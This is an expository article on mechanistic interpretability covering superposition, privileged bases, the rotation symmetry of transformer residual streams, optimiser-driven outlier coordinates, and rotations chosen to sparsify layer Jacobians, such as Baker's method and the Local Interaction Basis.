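# Finding interpretable directions in neural networks with rotated or sparse bases, and whether the findings transfer across architectures

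## Axes, features and superposition

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and the next layer computes its own list from that one. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that govern these computations, until the outputs fit the training examples. Nobody chooses what each entry of an activation vector stands for, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. One approach uses the fact that the same activation vector can be described along many different sets of axes, and some of these descriptions may be much easier for a person to understand than others.

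A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each number the function outputs is the activation of one neuron.

### The networks

Small image classifiers are the easiest models to test a method on. MNIST contains greyscale 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. InceptionV1 is a larger image classifier from Google that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Researchers have examined many of its neurons individually.

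In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, do the same. A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every block updates it in two stages. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP then works on each token's vector alone: it spreads the vector over a hidden layer, usually a much wider one, applies a nonlinearity to each hidden unit, and maps the result back. Both stages add their output to a running sum, the residual stream:

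new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The hidden units of the MLP are neurons in the sense above, but the entries of the residual stream are not, because no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time.

### Bases, rotations and features

A basis is a set of axes for describing an activation vector, with one number per axis. The default basis has one axis for each entry of the vector. A rotation replaces these axes with others, which changes the numbers but preserves all lengths and angles. It is represented by an orthogonal matrix R, meaning that RᵀR is the identity, and the rows of R are the new axes. The vector h becomes Rh, and multiplying by Rᵀ recovers h, so no information is lost. The next layer can also compute the same result from the rotated vector. If it originally multiplies h by a weight matrix W, replacing W with WRᵀ gives the same product, since WRᵀRh = Wh.

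Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. Features have proved hard to define strictly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. They found "any function of the input" too loose, because it allows arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car, and "any property that people understand" too narrow, because a network that predicts protein structure might learn a chemical regularity before any chemist does. They tentatively settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a more testable standard, under which a feature's activation should predict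 the concept and changing the activation should change the network's behaviour accordingly.

Most of the methods also assume that a feature is a direction. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activation vector is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

The best-known evidence that neural networks represent concepts as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation that fails for some concepts, which seems right.

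Feature directions often don't lie along neuron axes, so a network can't always be interpreted one neuron at a time. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for both cats and cars. Researchers have found such neurons in brains as well as in artificial networks (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A polysemantic neuron can arise in at least two quite different ways, both of which can be shown in two dimensions.

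### Two features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and, for now, no nonlinearity. It stores one feature along (1, 1)/√2 and another along (1, −1)/√2. If the features have values f₁ and f₂, the first neuron's activation is (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and the second's is (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, so someone who studied them one at a time would call both polysemantic.

The two features can still be separated, because their directions are at right angles and a 45-degree rotation lines the axes up with them. If f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 1, the neuron activations are 2.83 and 1.41, neither of which matches a feature value. Along the rotated axes, the same vector has coordinates 3 and 1. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same 45-degree rotation in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They conclude that polysemantic neurons are a property of the coordinate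 system, whereas the angle between two feature directions stays the same under every rotation.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three features can also lie in the same plane at 120 degrees to one another, along (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). No rotation can align each feature with its own axis, because the plane has only two axes. Rotation also preserves angles, so the features stay 120 degrees apart, while the axes meet at 90.

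The natural way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two −0.5 readings are interference. Because they are negative here, a ReLU removes them and leaves 1, 0 and 0. Shi and colleagues show that this recovery is exact at any strength when only one feature is active.

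It fails when features are active together. If the first two features have strength 1, each reading is 0.5. If the first has strength 1 and the second 0.4, the readings are 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU sets the second to zero, so the weaker feature is lost. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from an input with no active features.

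In this arrangement, called superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. The definition Shi and colleagues adopt also requires that a single decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy, since otherwise any set of overlapping directions would qualify. Some overlap is unavoidable. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of distinct directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in a plane this bound is 1.5, which the triangle meets exactly. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension, so layers with thousands of dimensions can store far more features with little overlap between any two.

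If the features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, it is enough to find the right rotation, which describes the m activations with m other numbers. The triangle has more features than dimensions, so it needs a sparse dictionary. This is a learned list of directions, longer than the activation vector, from which a few at a time add up to that vector. Older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot find more directions than there are dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues give this as a key reason why the field moved to dictionaries, especially those learned by sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild an activation vector from a few active directions).

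With the extra axes, an activation vector no longer has a single description. The triangle's three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged, and infinitely many descriptions fit. Dictionary methods favour the sparsest description, meaning the one with the fewest active directions. This rule gives the right answer in the earlier case where the ReLU failed, with strengths of 1 and 0.4, because every other description with non-negative strengths uses all three directions. It is harder to determine whether the network itself works with the sparsest description of a real activation vector.

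### The toy model experiments

The idea of superposition predates any demonstration of it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a paper on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern notion to early studies of embeddings. The idea was hard to test because nobody has a list of the true features of a real network. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoided this problem by defining the features themselves.

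Each input in their basic experiment was a list of n artificial features. A feature was zero with some fixed probability, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that the network gives to feature i, so the geometry is visible in W after training. Training minimised the squared error of the rebuilt list, with some features weighted more heavily than others. The researchers varied the number of features and dimensions, how rarely the features occurred and how heavily each one was weighted, and compared the results with those of the same network without the final ReLU.

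With five features and two dimensions, the network represented more features when they were rarer. When the features were always present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Runs with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions showed a similar pattern, with the less important features overlapping first. However rare the features were, the network without the ReLU stored only as many as it had dimensions, choosing the most important ones.

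The explanation is that storing another feature reduces the error on that feature but adds error to the features it overlaps with. Without a ReLU, the added error always outweighs the reduction. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active, as in the triangle, and rarer features make such inputs more common relative to inputs where several features are active. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. One ReLU reads the positive side and another reads the negative side, and they are wrong only when both features are on. If each feature is on with probability p, sharing gives an average squared error of 2p², while storing one feature and treating the other as always off gives p. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. A linear readout of the shared number explains at most half of either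 feature's variance, whatever p is.

Elhage and colleagues studied the same case of two features and one dimension by training ten networks at each combination of rarity and importance. The second feature switched abruptly between being ignored, sharing the dimension and occupying it alone. In a larger run, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed separate small shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers suspected that some of this regularity was specific to the toy model.

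Two further versions added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gave it proper neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when features were common, but neurons became polysemantic as features grew rarer. One of these networks had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons, although the straightforward method needs two neurons per feature. When features were rare, it produced useful approximations for more features than it could have handled with separate neurons for each. This showed computation on overlapping features, while the earlier runs had shown only storage.

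Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results before publication, though the Redwood group found that the boundaries between regimes depend a good deal on the activation function. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) keeps the same set-up but gives all features equal importance. It distinguishes a partial regime, in which features overlap and some are still lost, from a full one, in which the network represents every feature.

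Small networks learn superposition when features are rare and outnumber the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built both conditions into their data. They had reasons to expect real data to meet them too (most words in a text have nothing to do with any given celebrity, for example). But their evidence from real networks was mostly that polysemantic neurons exist and that InceptionV1 has more of them in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. This is fairly weak support, because features at right angles can also produce polysemantic neurons. They acknowledged that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

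Researchers still dispute whether large models store features in superposition. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is valid or merely useful. In late 2026 Barez and colleagues still called it a hypothesis for large language models, and noted that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, so their success does not prove it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend the neuron basis, reporting in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the directions of sparse autoencoders.

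If large models rely on superposition, any rotation will miss features, however well chosen. If they don't, a dictionary may use extra computation to split up features that a rotation, or the neurons themselves, would have shown. Geometry alone is not enough to decide between the two methods, so we also have to ask whether the network uses the directions a method finds or whether they are only easy to interpret. Two other questions are whether the search is computationally feasible in a model with billions of weights, and whether the results transfer to the same network retrained from another random start, to a different architecture, or from a classifier of handwritten digits to a large language model.

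## Which axes an architecture and its training single out

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training singles out, so that features tend to line up with them. Whether a layer has one depends largely on what the network does next with the activation vector. A function that acts on each number in the vector separately gives the axes a special role, while matrix multiplication does not, because the weight matrix can absorb a rotation.

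### Where a nonlinearity fixes the axes

Suppose two hidden units have the values (3, −1) before a ReLU, which turns them into (3, 0). Rotating this vector by 45 degrees before the ReLU gives (2.83, 1.41). Both numbers are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The rotation has changed the function, and in general no later weight matrix can undo the change for every input.

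An orthogonal matrix R commutes with a ReLU exactly when it reorders the units. A ReLU does not change an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so if R commutes with the ReLU, the ReLU must not change the rotated input either. The rotated input is a column of R, so R has no negative entries. An orthogonal matrix without negative entries has exactly one 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it only reorders the units.

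The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP has a privileged basis, as do most layers of an image classifier. This is one reason to build circuits from MLP neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents only one feature. In the toy models with a ReLU on the hidden layer, neurons still became polysemantic when features were rare.

### The rotation symmetry of transformers

In a transformer's residual stream, only normalisation treats the entries individually. Everything else reads from the stream or writes to it through a matrix. Suppose someone replaces the stream x with Rx throughout a trained model, for any orthogonal R, and changes the weights by two rules:

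reading matrix: W becomes WRᵀ

writing matrix: V becomes RV

The model's outputs stay the same. The token embeddings write to the stream first, so the stream starts as Rx. Each block then normalises what it reads. Recent models mostly use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves, so normalising Rx gives Rn, where n is the normalised x.

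RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, and this step does depend on the axes. But the gains form a diagonal matrix G that sits directly in front of the reading matrix, so WG can replace W before the rotation, with every gain set to 1. The rotated model then computes

WGRᵀRn = WGn

which is what the original computed. Attention and the MLP neurons therefore receive the same numbers as before and produce the same activations a. The block writes RVa, and the new stream is

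Rx + RVa = R(x + Va)

This is the original stream rotated by R. The same argument applies to every block, and the last reading matrix, which converts the stream into a score for each possible next token, cancels the final R. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, but the writing matrices can absorb that step too.

*ARO* (2026) proves the result for every orthogonal R, so a continuous family of weight settings computes the same function. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) compares this redundancy to gauge invariance in physics. A narrower version keeps the gains and only swaps axes or flips their signs, moving each gain with its axis. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves the reading and writing rules for this case, including that biases added to the stream transform with it while those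 inside attention heads stay the same.

An attention head's value matrix passes a short vector to its output matrix, with no nonlinearity acting on the entries. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse, on the sides where they meet, therefore leaves the head's output unchanged. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) discusses this larger symmetry and proposes rewriting transformers in terms of quantities that don't depend on the choice of axes.

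Convolutional residual networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, also keep a running sum. In the standard ResNet, a ReLU acts on the sum itself after each addition. In the later "pre-activation" design, each block applies per-channel normalisation and a ReLU to the stream before any filter that could undo a rotation. Both designs privilege the stream's own channels, so a finding about the axes of a ResNet's stream needs separate testing in a transformer.

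### Two early tests on image classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random directions in a layer's activation space. For each unit, they collected the held-out images that activated it most. For each random direction v, they collected the held-out images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with v. In both a convolutional network for MNIST and AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, the top images for a random direction seemed to share a property, just as those for a unit did. In the MNIST network, for instance, the top images for one unit were digits with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the neurons were no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer.

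In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that a layer's units detect instead of inspecting the units by eye. They assembled a dataset of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the regions labelled with each concept. They scored each match as the area of overlap divided by the combined area, and counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

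In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the fifth convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts. They also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers of the rotation matrix, and the number of concepts detected fell as the rotation grew. The drop couldn't reflect lost information, since the later layers can undo a rotation. They checked this by retraining the top layers, which reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones.

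Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much of each direction's behaviour the researchers examined. Szegedy and colleagues looked at only the few images that activated each direction most, and these can look coherent even for a random mixture of units if one strongly active unit dominates it. Bau and colleagues scored how well each direction matched a concept across the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues found that the best rotated direction for heads had top images that looked highly consistent, yet it matched heads less well across all the images. The 2017 test by Bau and colleagues is therefore stronger, although it can only detect concepts on its list.

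A random rotation scrambles whatever alignment the neurons have, so the drop shows only that neurons do better than typical directions in that layer. A carefully chosen rotation might still outperform the neurons.

### Oversized coordinates in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers observed that a few residual stream coordinates in large language models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This conflicts with the symmetry argument, which implies that a transformer's residual stream should have no privileged basis. If feature directions were unrelated to the axes, each feature should spread over all d coordinates and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each.

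Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated the puzzle at Anthropic with a model of 200 million parameters. Its stream had 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them reached outlying values. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also computed the kurtosis of each activation vector's entries h around their mean μ:

kurtosis = average of (h − μ)⁴ ÷ (average of (h − μ)²)²

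The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a normal distribution, and so do the entries of a sum of such directions. A stream without a privileged basis should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. A higher value is evidence of privileged axes, though a value of 3 doesn't rule them out. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

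The researchers then tested possible causes of the outliers. LayerNorm depends on the axes, so they replaced it with a version that had no mean subtraction and a single gain for the whole vector. The outliers remained and, if anything, grew. Rotating the trained model by the rules derived above changed its loss by far less than a new random seed did, which is evidence against the suggestion that rounding does less harm when large and small features occupy separate coordinates.

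Because rounding might still matter during training, Elhage and colleagues also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model every layer used the same rotation, and in another each read and write had its own. Both performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of both streams was about 3. With the shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared when the activations were rotated back into the axes the layers computed in. With independent rotations, only slight traces remained. The outliers therefore followed the axes in which the weights were stored, and many layers had to share those axes to produce them. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard optimiser for updating weights during training, because it was the strongest remaining operation that depended on the axes.

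### Why Adam depends on the axes and SGD does not

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, subtracts a multiple of the gradient G from the weights, so W becomes W − ηG, where η is the step size. If a reading matrix is stored in rotated form as WRᵀ, the chain rule makes its gradient GRᵀ. The update is then

WRᵀ − ηGRᵀ = (W − ηG)Rᵀ

Rotating the stream and then taking an SGD step gives the same result as taking the step and then rotating. This holds for every step, even with momentum, because momentum only adds up past gradients. Weight matrices usually start from random values that favour no direction, so SGD does not favour the stream's axes over other directions.

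Adam instead divides each entry of a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of that entry's squares. Squaring entry by entry doesn't commute with rotation. If two weights have gradient (3, 1), Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so the step is proportional to (1, 1). If the coordinates are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam's step is again proportional to (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. An SGD step would be proportional to (3, 1) in the original coordinates in both cases.

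The direct test is to train one model with each optimiser. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rises above 100 under Adam and stays near 0 under SGD with momentum. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the comparison is practical only at small scale.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a broader comparison on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, including RMSProp, which keeps Adam's scaling but drops its averaging of gradients, and their own OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated basis and rotates the step back. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

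| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer training | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer training | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The OrthoAdam run is the most informative because it keeps the adaptive scaling and changes only the axes it is applied along. It is also good evidence that the outliers aren't needed for performance. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the oversized coordinates represent nothing meaningful in the text, because the same ones are large whatever the input. If so, privileged axes in the residual stream aren't necessarily interpretable.

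Adam does work better with the usual axes of the weights. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 significantly worse after a random rotation of all the parameters, and *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) also found that certain rotations made Adam perform worse. This seems compatible with the Anthropic result, because a rotation of all the parameters mixes weights from unrelated parts of the network, whereas Anthropic's rotations mixed only the coordinates of the residual stream.

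### Adam is not the whole cause

The models in the table above use a single normalisation gain and a modified attention softmax. The softmax normally converts attention scores into weights that sum to 1, but the modified version lets a head attend to nothing. When Kaul and colleagues restored separate gains for each coordinate, the kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose back to 381. This fits the symmetry argument, because each gain belongs to a particular axis during training, even though the gains can be folded away afterwards. Restoring the ordinary softmax gave a kurtosis of 323, which is harder to explain because the softmax acts on attention scores that don't change when the stream is rotated. In a longer run with the ordinary softmax, the kurtosis was high mainly on the first token of the text, at 446 compared with 20 elsewhere.

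Normalisation also matters in a way the 2023 tests did not address. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, still with Adam, had a peak kurtosis below 10, compared with over 600 for the standard design. They measured kurtosis across the typical sizes of the coordinates, so their figures aren't comparable with those above. Yet normalisation without any learned gains, which treats all axes alike, still produced outliers. They also tried SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam's calculation in rotated axes derived from gradient statistics. In a 125-million-parameter model with normalisation, it cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity. They suggest that extreme outliers come from an interaction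 between normalisation layers and optimisers like Adam, which seems to me the best reading of the evidence so far.

Experiments with Muon, a more recent optimiser, support this. Muon takes the matrix of accumulated gradients, writes it as UΣVᵀ (two orthogonal factors and a diagonal one), and uses UVᵀ as the step. Rotating the stream rotates only one of the orthogonal factors, so Muon commutes with rotation as SGD does. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Muon on models of 1.4 billion parameters. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon when the token embeddings were trained with Adam. It fell to 0.04 only when the models also used a single normalisation gain and a learned matrix that spread out the embeddings' outliers. With all three changes, training stayed free of outliers over a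 trillion tokens.

Several large current models no longer rely on Adam alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon. Given Park and colleagues' results, the switch alone is not a reason to assume that these models' residual streams lack privileged axes. The optimizer also affects outliers outside language models. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) finds that Adam produces more outliers than SOAP in networks that compress images.

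A rival account, from the 2026 paper *TWEO*, traces extreme outliers to weight matrices whose rows or columns have become nearly parallel. The paper adds a loss term that reduces peak values from over 10,000 to under 20. In a Qwen language model, random tokens produce peaks almost as large as real text does (1,622 on average, against 1,690), so the content of the text can't be the main trigger. The two accounts may explain different things. Parallel weights could explain why some activations become huge, while the choice of optimiser helps explain why those activations point along an axis when they could point in any direction.

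The outliers are easy to remove from a trained model. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the model's stream so that no coordinate stands out, which lets its numbers be stored in 4 bits with little loss. Before this rounding, the rotated model gives the same outputs as the original, so the outliers reflect how training stored the function. Another training run could store the same function in a rotated stream, which complicates any comparison between separately trained models.

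### Privilege that depends on content

Directions can also stand out because of their role in the computation, regardless of the coordinates. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Guda starts with the row of the final reading matrix for the token the model is about to predict, which gives a direction in the stream. Guda removes that direction from the activation vectors and sorts the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them across prompts, from a small high-variance group, D, through a second group, S, to a remainder with over 98% of the dimensions. Rotating the model rotates all of these directions together, so this structure, unlike a fixed outlier coordinate, is consistent with the symmetry.

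D was narrow in all 18 models, which came from six families and had streams of 2,880 to 8,192 coordinates. In the ten instruction-tuned models, it had about four effective dimensions on a set of short questions. More varied prompts widened it, but rewording the same questions hardly did. Guda then scrambled each group in those ten models by applying a fixed random rotation about 70% of the way through the layers at every step of text generation. Scrambling D changed the first token for 64% of prompts. Scrambling S made the text diverge after five or six tokens on average, and scrambling a random set of 12 directions made it diverge after about 23.

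The results show that a few directions have a large and immediate effect on the output, but their link to the predicted token is less certain. That token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. Almost any two directions are nearly at right angles in thousands of dimensions, so the angle alone means little. The near-right angle also suggests that removing the predicted direction barely changes D. D may therefore be close to what an ordinary ranking by variance would find. Scrambling high-variance directions moves the activation vector further, which could explain much of the difference in timing. Guda found that the local geometry differed from an ordinary variance ranking, especially on the most varied prompts, but has not yet repeated the analysis starting from the directions of other tokens.

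## Rotations that make the computation between layers sparse

A direction can be easy to interpret but have no particular role in the network's later computation. One way to account for that computation is to choose axes so that each coordinate in one layer affects only a few in the next. A person could then trace an output back through a small number of causes.

The Jacobian of a layer measures these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j, so a zero means that a small change in that input has no effect on that output. Suppose a layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both outputs depend on both inputs, and all four entries of the Jacobian are 1 or −1. If we rotate the outputs by 45 degrees, each new output depends on only one input, and two of the four entries become zero.

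### A rotation for each layer

In 2022, Garrett Baker proposed searching for such rotations by gradient descent and tried the idea on a small MNIST classifier. The network had three weight matrices, M₁, M₂ and M₃, with a nonlinearity NL after each of the first two. Baker scored the sparsity of a matrix A by a sum over its entries a:

S(A) = −Σ 1/(|a| + 0.1)

A lower score means a sparser matrix. An entry of 0 contributes −10, an entry of 0.1 contributes −5 and an entry of 1 contributes about −0.9. In the example above, the score falls from −3.6 to −21.3. Rotation preserves the sum of the squared entries, so the search can't lower the score by shrinking the whole matrix.

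The method works forward from the pixels, using the Jacobians at one input. After each choice, the next layer undoes the previous rotation, so the network's output stays the same:

J₁ = Jacobian of NL(M₁x); choose R₁ to minimise S(R₁J₁)

J₂ = Jacobian of NL(M₂R₁ᵀh₁), where h₁ is the rotated first layer; choose R₂ to minimise S(R₂J₂)

J₃ = Jacobian of M₃R₂ᵀh₂, where h₂ is the rotated second layer; choose R₃ to minimise S(R₃J₃)

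Baker started from the pixels because they are already meaningful axes and because simple features, such as a line in one corner, depend only on nearby pixels. The same procedure could start from the output classes and run backwards.

An ordinary gradient step on R would usually produce a matrix that is no longer orthogonal. Baker therefore wrote each rotation as

R = exp(B − Bᵀ)

where B is any square matrix. The difference A = B − Bᵀ changes sign when transposed, so RᵀR = exp(−A)exp(A) = I. Gradient descent can adjust B freely and always get a valid rotation. This form leaves out reflections, but flipping an axis doesn't change the size of any entry, so it doesn't affect the score.

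The results were preliminary. Baker found almost no room for improvement in the first and last layers, and the search returned the identity matrix for the last layer. The middle layer changed drastically.

### Objections to the proposal

Readers pointed out that a Jacobian at a single input may not represent the layer. For example, a ReLU unit's row in the Jacobian is all zeros for an image that leaves the unit off, but contains the unit's weights for an image that turns it on. The readers suggested looking for one rotation that makes the Jacobian sparse at many inputs. Baker intended to try this but worried about how much computation it would take, and asked whether a rotation fitted to a few inputs would work on the rest.

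Sparsity across many inputs is also much better evidence of structure in the network than sparsity on one input. The QR decomposition, a standard factorisation, gives a rotation that makes any square matrix triangular. For a 100-by-100 Jacobian, this guarantees 4,950 zeros out of 10,000 entries, even if the entries are random numbers. If one rotation is used for 100 unrelated Jacobians of that size, the same guarantee of 4,950 zeros covers less than 0.5% of the entries.

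Another objection was that the rotation that gives a layer sparse outputs may not be the one that gives the next layer sparse inputs. If the axes reflect something the network relies on, the two rotations should roughly match, so a reader proposed computing them separately and comparing them. Baker doubted that they would match, though the identity matrix in the last layer was slight evidence that they might. Baker had not derived the basis from any principle and regarded it as a possibly useful tool.

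The most basic objection was that no rotation can undo superposition. One reader replied that if a network merges dog heads and car fronts because they never appear together in training, it treats them as the same thing, so the merged axis is correct. Another answered that the network can still tell them apart when they appear separately. The second reply seems right, since even when two features share a single number, its sign can distinguish them.

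### Skip connections tie the rotations together

Baker's classifier was a plain chain of layers. In a residual network or a transformer, a block computes x + F(x), so its Jacobian is I + J, where J is the Jacobian of F. With rotation R₁ before the block and R₂ after it, the Jacobian becomes

R₂(I + J)R₁ᵀ = R₂R₁ᵀ + R₂JR₁ᵀ

The first term is the skip path, which carries the stream past the block unchanged. When R₁ and R₂ are equal, this term is the identity, with one nonzero entry per coordinate, but when they are unrelated it is a rotation matrix with almost no zeros. In GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 coordinates, unrelated rotations would increase the skip path from 768 connections to about 590,000. Even a difference of 5 degrees in a single plane adds two entries of size 0.09. R₁ and R₂ can differ without adding connections only if R₂ has the same axes as R₁ in a different order or with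 some signs flipped.

The two terms could cancel at a particular input, leaving a sparse sum. But J varies with the input while R₂R₁ᵀ is fixed, so the terms are unlikely to cancel across a whole dataset unless the block makes nearly the same linear change to every input.

Since the argument applies to every block, each rotation must be nearly the same as the next. The axes could change slowly with depth, but keeping every skip path fully sparse requires one rotation for the whole residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) faced the same constraint in *SliceGPT*, where they rotated transformers to shrink them.

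Sharing one rotation across layers makes the search much harder. A rotation of 768 coordinates has 294,528 free angles. Baker's method would choose a new set of angles at every layer, whereas a shared rotation has to use one set to make the Jacobians of all 24 attention and MLP stages in GPT-2 small sparse. One reader of Baker's proposal had already tried a shared rotation, built from the main directions of the embeddings, on the image transformer in CLIP and the language model GPT-J. It seemed to make weights near the first layer sparser, but the effect faded with depth and was much weaker in GPT-J. This would be expected if axes that make one layer's weights sparse don't do the same for other layers.

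### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) developed a more systematic method that uses gradients from a whole dataset. The method (LIB) assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, although the features need not line up with neurons. The researchers left out superposition because they wanted to test the simplest version of their theory first, and to take an approach that didn't depend on the same assumptions as other groups' work.

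The first stage is principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each layer, the method subtracts the mean activation vector, rotates onto these directions, drops any with almost no variance, and rescales the rest so that all have variance 1. If U is the rotation and D is the diagonal matrix of variances, an activation vector h becomes

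z = D^(−1/2) U(h − mean)

The second stage works backwards from the last layer, where the basis is simply the principal components without rescaling. For each earlier layer, the method computes the Jacobian J of the next layer's LIB coordinates with respect to z at many inputs. It then averages JᵀJ over those inputs and factorises the result:

M = average of JᵀJ = VᵀΛV

The rows of V are the new axes, and the diagonal entries of Λ measure how strongly the next layer responds to each. The method drops axes with almost no effect and scales each remaining axis by the square root of its entry in Λ, so the final coordinates are Λ^(1/2)Vz.

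For example, suppose z has two coordinates, a and b, with the same variance in every direction, and the next layer computes only 3(a + b)/√2. PCA can't distinguish between the directions. Every entry of M is 4.5, and factorising M gives the direction (1, 1)/√2 with strength 9 and (1, −1)/√2 with strength 0. LIB keeps the first direction, scales it by 3 and drops the second.

LIB rescales the axes between its two rotations, so it is a more general change of axes than a rotation. It gives each layer its own basis but still accounts for skip connections. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the residual stream as an extra input that every layer passes through to its output, so the Jacobian includes the skip path. If a block added nothing to the stream, M would equal VᵀΛV for the next layer's V and Λ, and the method would give the same basis on both sides of the block. Neighbouring bases should therefore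 differ mainly where a block changes the stream substantially.

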